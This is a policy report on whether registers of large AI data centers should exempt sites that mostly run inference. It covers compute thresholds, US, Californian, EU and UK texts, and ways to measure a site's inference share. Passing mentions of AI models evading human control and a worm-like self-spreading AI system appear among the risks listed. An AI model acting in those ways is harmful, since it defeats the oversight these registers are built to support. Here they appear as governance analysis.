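# Whether registers of large AI data centers should exempt sites that mostly run inference

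## Registers of large AI data centers and the problem of inference

A register of AI data centers is a public authority's list of sites with large numbers of AI chips. Under capacity-based registration, an operator must report a site once its installed computing capacity passes a set figure, whatever the site is used for. The US Department of Commerce proposed such a rule in 2024, and members of Congress introduced bills in 2026 that would instead make large sites report because of their demand for electricity and water. Capacity is fairly easy to count, but it does not show whether the machines are training new AI models or running finished ones for people and programs, which engineers call inference. Anyone who writes a capacity-based rule therefore has to decide whether a site that mostly runs inference should register.

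### What the buildings contain and what happens in them

Epoch AI, a research organisation, defines an AI data center as one or more neighbouring buildings (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) that share a hardware owner or facility operator and run chips specialised for AI. The chips are mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, or custom designs such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI estimates the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and construction data. The 99 sites it tracks have a combined capacity of about 20.4 gigawatts, including the overhead for power supply, networking and cooling, compared with New York City's peak demand of about 11 gigawatts.

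An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and instructions for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training is computation that changes the weights. It begins with pre-training, in which software runs a huge body of text or other data through the model in batches, adjusting the weights after each batch to make the model's predictions slightly more accurate. Fine-tuning follows, with shorter runs on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a person or program grades the attempts, and an update step, which is also training, shifts the weights towards the better ones.

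Inference is running a model with its weights fixed to produce output, whether for customers, the developer's own staff or other programs. A single request takes far less computation than a training run. But according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, total inference for a widely used system can exceed the computation spent on training it by several orders of magnitude, because hundreds of millions of users may each send requests. The article also notes that training takes a great deal of computation in a short period inside one closed system, usually a supercomputer, whereas each piece of generated text draws on its own copy of the model, and those copies can run on separate machines elsewhere.

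The same hardware can run both training and inference. The industry now commonly measures computing capacity in NVIDIA H100 chips, and NVIDIA markets the H100 for both uses on its product page. It adds that data center managers often reconfigure their computing resources as workloads change.

### Telling the authority and needing its permission

Registration requires an operator to give the authority information, whereas licensing requires the operator to get the authority's permission. The Commerce proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), was a registration scheme. A company with a large enough cluster of chips would have emailed the department's Bureau of Industry and Security each quarter, listing what it had acquired and what it planned to acquire in the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. The bureau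 would not have approved or refused anything. A 2023 executive order mandated the proposal, and President Trump revoked that order on entering office.

Unlike a register, a licensing scheme would give someone the power to refuse. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how companies that rent out computing power could help to regulate AI, gives examples: a provider restricts access for a developer that has no licence, or refuses to run an unlicensed model. Exempting inference sites from licensing would spare them a possible veto and delay, whereas exempting them from a register spares them only a filing and leaves the state with less information. Arguments about the burden of licensing, or about the danger of going without it, therefore apply less strongly to a register.

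### What 10^20 operations per second amounts to

The unit in these rules is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication or addition. FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures its speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* compares the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled. In the same comparison, installed capacity is the car's top speed. It is the most operations per second that a site's AI chips could perform together, rather than the number they do perform.

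The Commerce proposal set its trigger for computing clusters at 10^20 operations per second, and that will serve as the running figure. Converting it into chips takes three steps. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, a teraFLOPS being 10^12 FLOP/s, with an asterisk beside the number. According to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a specification page from a university computing service, the asterisk means "with sparsity", and the values halve without it. (Sparsity is a mode in which the chip skips part of the multiplications in a model that has many zeros among its weights. Few rule-writers want to credit a chip with work that it skips, and the Commerce text rules it out.) Half of 1,979 teraFLOPS is about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^15. The last step is a division:

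10^20 ÷ (9.895 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

The running figure is thus about 100,000 H100s. At a maximum of 700 watts each, the chips alone could draw some 70 megawatts, before their servers, network and cooling. The result depends on the way of counting, and by more than one might expect:

| Way of counting | Rate of one H100 | H100s needed for 10^20 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | about 990 teraFLOPS | about 101,000 |
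| 16-bit, with sparsity | 1,979 teraFLOPS | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1,979 teraFLOPS | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 teraFLOPS | about 25,300 |

The Commerce trigger excludes sparsity but names no number format, so an operator and an official could arrive at thresholds that differ by a factor of two. From here on, this report uses the convention in the first row. One H100-equivalent is therefore the computing capacity of one H100, about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and the unit lets us compare sites that use Google or Amazon chips with sites that use Nvidia's. Epoch AI uses the same unit but computes it from 8-bit specifications, which makes no difference for H100s but can change the count for other chips.

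The Commerce proposal had a second trigger, for single training runs of more than 10^26 operations. At full speed, a site with 10^20 FLOP/s could complete a run of that size in about eleven and a half days. No real run keeps every chip at its peak, but at a third of peak the run would take about five weeks, which is still short enough for the site to matter to anyone who wants to know where the largest models are trained.

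When the proposal appeared in September 2024, its threshold was close to the capacity of the largest existing sites. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and Epoch AI's estimates for that month show only one site at 100,000 H100-equivalents, SpaceXAI's Colossus 1. The same estimates show about twenty by the end of May 2026. Epoch AI puts the largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, some fifteen times the threshold. Individual estimates may be off by a third or more, but the growth is clear. A fixed threshold therefore covers more kinds of site each year, including some its drafters may not have had in mind.

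### Two sites that look the same

Suppose two companies each install 101,000 H100s. At the first site, all the chips train one model. Each chip processes a slice of the training data, the chips exchange results over a fast network, and the software adjusts the weights. This cycle repeats for weeks until the model is finished. At the second site, the operator has loaded thousands of copies of a finished chat model, each onto a small group of chips. Incoming questions go to whichever copy is free. The copies don't need to exchange anything with each other, and their weights don't change.

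Both sites have an installed capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s, so a capacity trigger treats them alike. The Commerce version also required fast networking between the machines, which a site built only for chat might not need. If both operators bought the same network, that condition does not distinguish them either.

A capacity trigger is useful because an owner can count chips and read their specifications before anyone switches them on, and an outsider can make a rough estimate from the air. But Heim and colleagues identify a workload's type (large-scale training or inference, for instance) and the amount of computation it has consumed as the two facts that matter for governance, and a capacity figure contains neither. They think cloud companies mostly have the data to establish both already, from billing records and basic technical measurements.

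Average power consumption at the sites that Epoch AI tracks is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that one site may serve several companies. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic among the users of Colossus 2, and Anthropic as the user of sites that belong to Amazon. An entry that gives only the owner and size of such a site would leave out the company whose models run there. A trigger applied to one site at a time can also miss training altogether. Two campuses of 60,000 H100s each would both fall below the running figure, yet a developer could in principle link them for a single run. Epoch AI describes this as uncommon today and demonstrated so far only below frontier scale.

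### What a register is for

Whether it matters that the two sites look the same depends on what the authority wants to learn. Heim and colleagues write that oversight of computing power can serve security, record keeping, verification and enforcement. A register is mainly a form of record keeping, and it makes the other three possible, since an authority cannot inspect or restrict a site it does not know about.

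Drafters of capacity triggers usually want to know where frontier models, the most capable of their time, can be trained. Commerce argues in the Federal Register that the government needs to know how many companies are developing powerful models, how many plan to, and how many "have the computing hardware necessary" to do so. The first two groups are training models or preparing to. The third is anyone with enough chips, including the owner of a chat site with 101,000 H100s. A list of places where training happens can leave that owner out, but if the list is meant to show where training could happen, the omission creates a gap whose size depends on how fast the site could switch to training.

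The security considerations are somewhat different. Commerce wanted to know who possesses the weights of powerful models and how the holders protect them from theft. A site that answers chat requests holds a finished model's weights, often in many copies, so for this purpose it may deserve as much attention as the site where the model was trained. Heim and colleagues also mention that attacks on large deployments could shut down dozens of critical services nationwide, a risk that is greater at inference sites than at training sites.

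The third purpose is later enforcement. After an incident, investigators want to know whose machines did the work and where they are. If a legislature later requires evaluations, inspections or licences, officials need to know whom to contact. A register helps in both cases only if the entries exist before anyone needs them.

For some registers, the distinction between training and inference does not matter. The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in October 2026, would require operators to disclose ownership, energy and water use so that communities can judge proposed developments (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*). H.R. 9183, a House bill of June 2026, would require AI sites above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impacts every year, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves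 AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes that it covers training, inference and deployment. Neighbours who worry about the water supply have no reason to care whether a site trains models or runs them. An exemption for inference makes sense only in a register whose purpose concerns the models themselves.

### The question

For registers of that second kind, the question is whether inference-dominated sites should be exempt from some or all of the duty to report. An inference-dominated site is a data center that uses most of its AI compute for inference, by a measure the rule must specify. The capacity trigger would not change. A site above it would have to register unless its operator could show that the machines mostly serve finished models, and the authority would have to decide what evidence is enough.

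The case for an exemption is that registering inference sites is unnecessary and burdensome. If the register is meant to find frontier training, it does not need to include a building that answers chat requests all day. Including it means that its operator spends staff time each quarter on filings and follow-up questions, and that the officials who read them have less time for the sites that train. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* treats a threshold on training compute as a filter that should lead to closer scrutiny of a few potentially dangerous models. Heim and colleagues likewise favour a narrow scope, confined to the few customers at the frontier, because it keeps the costs of compliance and enforcement down. On this view, a register that fills up with inference sites as demand for AI services grows no longer singles out the sites that need scrutiny.

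Opponents of an exemption can answer, first, that exempt and registered sites contain the same chips. Repurposing a site for training after its operator built or declared it for inference may take little more than new software and a decision, and if the operator never had to register, the authority has no entry to compare with the site's later use. Second, they can answer that inference can be dangerous even if a site's use never changes. The dangers that Commerce listed when it defined the models of concern include help with making biological or chemical weapons, automated hacking, and the evasion of human control, and a model does these things during inference, when somebody runs it. One power that Heim and colleagues discuss for cloud companies is disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. Such a system would be running on inference machines, and whoever had to stop it would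 need to know where the large ones were.

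## How laws and proposals have worded the line between training and inference

The American texts that counted computing capacity had no clause on inference sites. Whether such a site had to report depended on a few words beside the capacity figure: "for training AI" in a federal order, "for AI training" in the rule that Commerce proposed under it, and "can be used for training" in a Californian bill. These differences could mean that the owner of the same building had to report under one text but not another.

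### Capacity "for training AI"

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed "a potential large-scale computing cluster". Each report had to give the cluster's location and total computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the order covered clusters whose machines were in a single data center, were connected by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI" (Federal Register, 2023).

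Commerce kept the figure in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), but it dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center, raised the minimum networking speed to 300 gigabits per second, and had operators measure capacity "for AI training, without sparsity". It defined training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data, such as pre-training or fine-tuning, but did not define inference.

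The owner of the chat site with 101,000 H100s might argue that the site has no capacity for training, because every chip serves customers. On this purpose reading, capacity is "for training" when somebody has set it aside for training. On a measurement reading, "for training" only means that capacity is counted at the speed the chips would reach if they were training. The measurement reading fits the texts better, because a "theoretical maximum" describes what machines could do, the order covered "potential" clusters, and "without sparsity" makes sense only as an instruction about measuring speed. On that reading, the chat site has 10^20 operations per second for training, and its owner must report. But neither text rules out the purpose reading, and a well-advised owner would have argued for it.

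Even on the measurement reading, the phrase could exclude chips built only to run finished models. Such a chip, if it lacks the arithmetic or memory that training needs, presumably adds little to a site's capacity for training. The exemption would then apply to the hardware, and an official could check it from a specification sheet.

The networking condition works in a similar way. Both texts count machines that are "transitively connected", which means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B to C, all three belong to one cluster. A chat site whose links are slower than the rule's threshold legally counts as many small clusters, none of them near 10^20. Commerce excluded more such sites, intentionally or not, when it raised the threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

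The trigger also applied only when a company acquired, developed or came into possession of a large cluster, or planned to. If nothing new happened after its first notice, the company confirmed this for seven quarters and could then stop reporting. If a company had bought chips to answer chat requests and begun to train on them three years later, the cluster trigger would not have applied again, because the company had acquired nothing new. Commerce would have learned of the change only if a single run passed 10^26 operations, the rule's other trigger.

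Through registration, officials would still have learned something about the chat site in its first year. Commerce's planned questions had to cover training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of red-teaming (testing by people who try to make a system misbehave). The site's owner would have had little to report on training, but the questions about weights would have applied in full if the site held the weights of a powerful model. Commerce estimated that the paperwork would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year.

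President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Commerce never finalized the rule. Commerce had relied on the Defense Production Act for its authority to collect the information, so another administration could propose the same rule without reviving the order, as long as Congress keeps that act in force.

### "Can be used for training" in California

*Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a California bill on the safety of frontier models, includes training capability in its definition of a computing cluster. In the text that both houses passed in August 2024, a cluster's machines must be networked at over 100 gigabits per second, have a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, and be machines that "can be used for training artificial intelligence". The training may be of any AI, so a site that could only fine-tune a small model would meet this last condition, and a chat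 site full of H100s certainly does.

The bill would have used this definition to decide which operators had to check their customers, but it would not have created a register. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill (roughly, one that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train), the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment method and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would have had to keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request, with fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation.

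The bill combined a capability test with a use test. A company that rented the whole chat site would use enough computing power to trigger the check within weeks, although it trained nothing. The operator would then record that the customer ran inference. An operator that used its machines only for its own products had no customer and therefore no duties under this section. One duty covered both training and inference. Operators had to be able to promptly shut down any resources that a customer was using "to train or operate models".

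According to the legislative summary in California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), the version of the bill circulating that April would have had operators assess whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model. The final text replaced "deploy" with "train", so operators would no longer have had to look out for customers running a finished model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no operator ever applied either version.

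### A licence that depends on training

In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS (2025), the Commerce bureau that had proposed the reporting rule, used training as a test for export licences. An exporter may need a licence if it knows that a foreign cloud company will use advanced chips to train AI models for parties with headquarters in China, Macau or certain other countries, and that the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who support such training may also need one. The statement does not mention inference, so this test may cover a data center in a third country that trains a model for a Chinese company but does not cover one that runs a finished model for it.

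Commerce wrote the licence trigger for training only, and leaving out inference was probably not an oversight. ST&R's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a trade law firm's summary of that month's announcements, includes a passage about American chips "used for training and inference of Chinese AI models", so Commerce evidently had inference in mind.

BIS also defines training more narrowly than it did in 2024. A 2025 footnote describes training as feeding "large quantities of data" into a model while optimization algorithms improve its performance. A short fine-tuning run on a few thousand examples was plainly training under the 2024 proposal, but whether it counts under the footnote is arguable.

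Other American export rules do not depend on use. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* reports a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever the chips are delivered. Whether a direct sale needs a licence therefore depends on the buyer's identity, while for a computing service it depends on training. Because exporters cannot see inside a customer's building, BIS used size as a warning sign. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes companion guidance that asks for extra review of data centers at or above 10 megawatts, since they might offer many chips for training. Ten megawatts could power at most about 14,000 H100s.

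The policy statement also covers changes in how chips are used after delivery, because export law counts a change in end use as a "transfer" even when the chips stay where they are. If a cloud company already has the chips and the exporter learns that they will now train models for a Chinese military end user, a licence may then be required. In the 2024 reporting proposal, the only comparable trigger was the 10^26-operation training run.

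### One site under three wordings

The difference between the wordings is clearest at a site that does both training and inference. Suppose an operator has 150,000 H100s on one fast network. On most days it uses 120,000 to answer chat requests and 30,000 to fine-tune its own models. The whole site has a capacity of about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, of which the fine-tuning chips provide about 3 × 10^19.

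If the rule covers clusters that "can be used for training", the operator registers 1.5 × 10^20 when the site opens, regardless of what the machines do from day to day.

If the rule covers capacity "for training", the measurement reading gives the same result. The purpose reading counts only the 3 × 10^19 set aside for training, which is below the threshold, so the operator files nothing. Until an agency or a court chooses between the readings, similar companies may reach opposite conclusions about whether they must file.

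When a rule says "used for training", its scope depends on the noun before that phrase. A rule about *sites* used for training covers all 150,000 chips, and it would also cover a pure chat site whose engineers fine-tuned a model there for one afternoon. A rule about *capacity* used for training counts only 3 × 10^19 operations per second and leaves the site out. If the operator moved 80,000 more chips to training, that capacity would rise to about 1.1 × 10^20, and the site would belong on the register until the run ended. Even at a third of their peak speed, the chips in training would complete 10^26 operations in about a month, so the run could start and finish between two quarterly filing dates. Commerce's demand for plans six months ahead would have helped only where the operator had already planned the run.

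A register of sites that "can be used for" training lists places where training could happen, while a register of sites "used for" training lists places where it is happening or recently happened. Wording that says only "for" training can produce either list. None of the three wordings depends on how much of a site's work is inference, so a drafter who wants to exempt sites that mostly run inference needs another clause that specifies the share and how to measure it.

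### Registering every chip and restricting only training

The texts described so far use the same wording to decide who must report and, in the export case, what is forbidden. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets separate criteria for reporting and prohibition. The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, and would have the United States and China lead such a halt. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist today.

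The proposed treaty's register would cover every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. That threshold is about 6,300 times lower than 10^20 FLOP/s. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each government would submit a list of these clusters with the location, type, number and connections of the chips, and would update it at least every 90 days. Sites that run inference would not be exempt, because the definition of AI chips includes inference as well as training, and the commentary extends the duty to any hardware that its owner could set up to train or run AI. Slow networking would not exempt a site either, since chips in the same place count together however they are connected.

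The restrictions apply only to training. Governments would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning runs above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Site owners could keep running existing models on their own machines, under monitoring. The monitors would initially have physical access to the chips, and their first task would be to distinguish inference on existing models from the training of new ones. The 16-chip line follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

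This design allows inference because everything is on the register. If inference sites were exempt, monitors could not tell whether the machines there were training. The permission also depends on no existing model being able to cause catastrophic harm through inference. If a developer had already trained such a model, Scher and colleagues argue, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means.

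The draft also removes the 10^20 figure's ambiguity about number formats. Scher and colleagues let operators measure capacity by multiplying a chip's speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. An H100 does 989 teraFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. In 8-bit arithmetic it is about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the product is almost the same.

### Rules that count megawatts

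The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 covers data centers by size, for reasons unrelated to training. Sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their energy performance, water use and other measures every year. The directive exempts sites that serve only defence or civil protection. It has no known exemption based on workload, and a rule about electricity would have little reason to include one. Half a megawatt could power at most about 700 H100s, so the reports cover inference sites far smaller than any proposed capacity register would.

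Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, would bring data centers under cyber security regulation from 1 megawatt, or from 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. Parliament may since have changed the figures or the wording. The duties include making themselves known to the regulator, managing security risks and reporting serious incidents. The threshold is higher for sites that serve only their owner because an outage there mainly harms the owner, whereas an outage at a site that rents out space or machines harms many other organizations. The thresholds therefore depend on whom a site serves, not on whether it does training or inference. A developer that trains models in its own building, for itself, would probably get the 10-megawatt threshold, while a company that houses other firms' inference machines would get the 1-megawatt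 one.

English-language news reports from October to December 2026 describe several American bills on data centers, but no bill in any country that would register AI sites by computing capacity. One may still exist in a state legislature or in a country whose press covers it in another language. The reported bills either measure sites in megawatts or cover all large data centers. The Data Center Oversight Act would have the Energy Information Administration, a federal statistics agency, collect and publish information on data centers. Edwards puts the fines for operators that fail to report at up to $1 million a day. KSL's *Utah senator proposes bills on data center transparency* describes a Senate bill from John Curtis and Lisa Blunt Rochester that would require federal agencies to publish national totals for the water, energy and emissions of large data centers. TechRadar's *US AI data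 centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* reports that the Senate has passed a bill under which sites above 20 megawatts would bear more of the cost of the electricity grid.

H.R. 9183, the environmental reporting bill of June 2026, goes furthest towards answering the question about inference. It names training, inference and deployment together, so an operator cannot avoid reporting by classifying a site as one rather than another. Broadband Breakfast reports that its 50-megawatt threshold applies to both single facilities and connected groups. At 700 watts a chip, 50 megawatts is at most about 71,000 H100s, so the bill would cover chat sites well below the running figure of 10^20 FLOP/s. The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers* reports that Democrats are expected to introduce a range of further bills when they take control of Congress in 2027.

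The table shows how each text would apply to the chat site with 101,000 H100s, assuming the site is in the territory the text covers, has fast networking and only ever runs finished models.

| Text | Status | What decides | Result for the chat site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | 10^20 operations per second "for training AI", in one data center | Reports, unless the purpose reading prevails |
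| Commerce proposal (2024) | Never final | 10^20 "for AI training, without sparsity" | Reports, unless the purpose reading prevails |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Governor Newsom vetoed it | 10^20, and "can be used for training" | No filing; operator checks large customers |
| BIS policy statement (2025) | Guidance on existing export rules | Knowledge that chips will train models for certain foreign parties | Outside this licence trigger |
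| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) | Proposal by researchers | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Goes on the register; may run existing models under monitoring |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive (2023) | In force | 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment | Reports every year |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (2025) | Bill, as introduced | 1 megawatt, or 10 if the site serves only its owner | Regulated at either threshold |
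| H.R. 9183 (2026) | Bill before the House | 50 megawatts, for training, inference or deployment | Reports every year |

A drafter could apply the British structure to computing capacity, with a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s for sites in general and, say, 10^21 for sites that mostly run inference. The chat site would then stay off the register until it had grown tenfold, to about a million H100s, a size that Colossus 2 has already passed. Only operators between the two thresholds would have to show that their sites mostly run inference, since no site below 10^20 would have to register and every site above 10^21 would.

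## Defining and measuring an inference-dominated data center

A higher threshold for sites that mostly run inference works only if operators and officials agree on what "mostly" and "inference" mean. An operator who wants the higher threshold has to state what percentage of its computation is inference. That percentage depends on four choices in the rule: whether it defines inference by the type of computation or by its purpose, which unit it uses to measure computation, how long a period the average covers, and whether it counts one site or everything the company runs. Any of these choices can change whether a site with mixed uses qualifies.

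### By operation or by purpose

Inference can be defined by operation or by purpose. By operation, computation is inference if the chips run a model with fixed weights rather than change the weights. By purpose, it is inference if it serves people who use a finished model, and research if it helps the company develop models. Under both definitions, a customer's chat request is inference and pre-training is not. When a developer runs a fixed-weight model for its own development work, that computation is inference by operation but research by purpose.

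Reinforcement learning uses inference to train a model. The model's attempts at a task, called rollouts, come before the update step and leave the weights fixed. Producing a rollout is the same kind of computation as answering a customer, but the developer uses the output only to train the model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, describes reinforcement learning as "inference-heavy" for this reason.

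Developers also use models to generate text and other material for training, known as synthetic data. Denain and Wu count this work as research and development (R&D). A developer may generate the data months before the training run and at a different site, so the machines that produce it may never update a model's weights. The company running a model and its users may also have different purposes. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The machines that ran Claude were serving user requests, but MiniMax was collecting training data. A purpose test therefore has to specify whose purpose counts, and a data center can hardly report what outside users do with the answers they receive.

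Evaluations test what a model can do and whether it behaves dangerously. Developers run them during training to decide whether to continue, and afterwards to decide whether to release the model. An evaluation does not change the model's weights, so the computation is inference, but its purpose is to develop the model.

The hardest case to classify is a developer's own use of its models, by staff and by research agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing code, with little supervision). An employee may ask a model to summarise a contract, which is office work that any other company would do as a paying customer. The same employee may then ask it to rewrite the training software, which is research. Such internal use may be growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, as of October 2026 the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents,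 at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

### One site with two answers

Suppose a developer runs a site and divides its chip-hours as follows. A chip-hour is one chip in use or reserved for one hour.

| Use | Share of chip-hours | By operation | By purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 45% | Inference | Inference |
| Internal use by staff and research agents | 20% | Inference | Research |
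| Rollouts | 10% | Inference | Research |
| Evaluations | 5% | Inference | Research |
| Weight updates | 20% | Training | Research |

The site is 80% inference by operation (45 + 20 + 10 + 5) but 45% by purpose. If the rule exempts sites that use more than half of their compute for inference, the operator is exempt under the operation definition but has to register under the purpose definition.

The 45% figure also depends on treating all internal use as research. If more than 5 of the 20 points of internal use were ordinary office work, and the rule counted that work as service, the site would also exceed one half when measured by purpose. An operator would then have good reason to describe as much internal use as possible as office work, and officials would have little to check the description against.

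The operation test is easier to apply because an engineer can usually tell whether a job changes a model's weights without considering anyone's intentions. But it can separate parts of the same development project. A developer could generate all the rollouts and synthetic data for a frontier model at one site and run the weight updates at another. The operation test would classify the first site as 100% inference, although it existed only to help make the new model. If the register is supposed to show where companies develop frontier models, the purpose test is more useful for that site.

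A drafter could have operators report a share for each of the table's five rows. Officials could then calculate either percentage, and would notice if a site's rollouts grew from 10% to 40% while its total for inference by operation stayed the same. The rule would still have to state which total decides the exemption. A cloud company would also need its customers to label their jobs, since it may know that a customer's chips are busy without knowing what they are being used for.

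### Chip-hours, operations, energy or money

The table uses chip-hours, which operators can get from the software that assigns jobs to machines. If a site has several kinds of chip, the rule needs to weight them, because an hour on a newer chip represents more capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts Nvidia's GB200 as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one. The rule also has to classify idle hours. A chip that an operator holds ready for evening traffic sits idle in the afternoon, but nobody else can use it, so it makes sense to count those hours as customer service.

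Inference has a smaller share when measured by operations performed than by chip-hours, because chips usually reach a smaller fraction of their peak speed when running models than when training them. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% of peak for pre-training. For reinforcement learning they give 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in an appendix, so even specialists are unsure of the figure. Suppose the example site reaches 25% of peak on weight updates and 10% on everything else. Out of 100 chip-hours, the 80 hours of inference contribute 80 × 0.10 = 8 units of computation and the 20 hours of updates contribute 20 × 0.25 = 5. Inference defined by operation is then 8/13 of the computation, or 62%, and customer service is 4.5/13, or 35%. If the threshold were two-thirds instead of one-half, the site would count as inference-dominated by chip-hours but not by operations performed, even with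 inference defined by operation in both cases.

Every site has an electricity meter, but it records the whole building, so the operator still has to divide the total between jobs. Measuring by energy also gives older chips more weight. Epoch AI's figures imply that an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, while a GB200 needs about 830 watts for each H100-equivalent. Suppose a site has equal computing capacity in both, and uses the H100s for inference and the GB200s for training. If all the chips draw that much power, the site is 50% inference by capacity and 64% by energy.

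Most published figures are in money, because companies have to keep accounts. But spending on compute includes more than chips. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* lists cloud fees, facilities, equipment leases and energy bills among Anthropic's costs. Prices also differ between contracts. Denain and Wu assume that one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A company that used equal numbers of chip-hours for inference at $3.00 and training at $1.50 would be 50% inference by chip-hours and 67% by spending. Such price gaps are realistic, since companies that run short of capacity pay more to rent chips at short notice. The research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic attributed a fall in its third-quarter margin in 2026 mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute, out of a compute bill of $9.9 billion.

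Whatever unit it uses, the rule has to define which compute counts toward the total. Many AI chips rank advertisements and videos, which is technically inference but has little to do with the models that most registers aim to find. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), outside estimates for mid-2025 split Meta's compute about equally between these recommendation systems and frontier AI. A site that used 60% of its chips to rank posts and 40% to train a frontier model would be inference-dominated if the total included ranking, but all of its counted compute would be training if the total left ranking out.

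Weighted chip-hours have the fewest problems for a register. Operators already have the records, the result does not depend on prices or on how well the software keeps chips busy, and the unit matches the installed capacity that triggers registration.

### The period over which a site is average

A site's share of inference can change within a day. People send fewer requests at night, and a developer that pays for the chips either way has a reason to train on them then. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. A site that served customers for 16 hours and trained for 8 would be 67% inference over the day, but an inspector who visited at noon would find only inference. A rule therefore needs to average the share over at least several days.

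Averaging over a long period can hide a large training run. Suppose a site with 10^20 FLOP/s of installed capacity spends about 35 days of the year on a training run of 10^26 operations, at a third of its peak speed, and the rest on inference. The site is 100% training over its 30 busiest training days, 38% over the quarter that contains the run, and less than 10% over the year. A "more than half" test would classify it as inference-dominated if applied to the quarter or the year.

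The test would allow even more training than this, because a site running at the same speed could train for just under half of every quarter and still qualify as mostly inference. It would complete about 1.3 × 10^26 operations each quarter, or about 5 × 10^26 over the year. Averaging the training share over a rolling 30 days and using the highest result from the past year would close most of this loophole, but a single month of heavy fine-tuning would then put an operator on the register for a year. New sites have no record, so their operators would have to give a forecast and correct it later.

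A very large site can do a lot of training even if it uses most of its capacity for inference. If Colossus 2 used 90% of its 1.5 million H100-equivalents for inference, the remaining 150,000 would still exceed the 10^20 FLOP/s figure used throughout this report. A definition of an inference-dominated site therefore needs a limit on the absolute capacity used for training as well as a minimum share for inference. Otherwise, larger sites could do more training and still be exempt.

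### The site or the company

A rule could apply the percentage to each site or to all of a company's sites together. Suppose a company has three sites with 100,000 H100s each, and training takes 90% of chip-hours at one site and 10% at each of the others. Across the company, training takes 37% of chip-hours, so a company-wide test would exempt all three sites, including the one used mostly for training. A site test would register that one and exempt the others, which is better for a register that lists sites. But a site test gives less information about a developer that pools its compute and moves work between sites from month to month.

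The site test requires information from whoever uses the machines, who is often not the owner. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI's parent company. The owner could report the size of Colossus 1, but only Anthropic would know how much of the chips' time goes to inference. Calculating that percentage for Colossus 2 would require figures from both the tenants and SpaceXAI.

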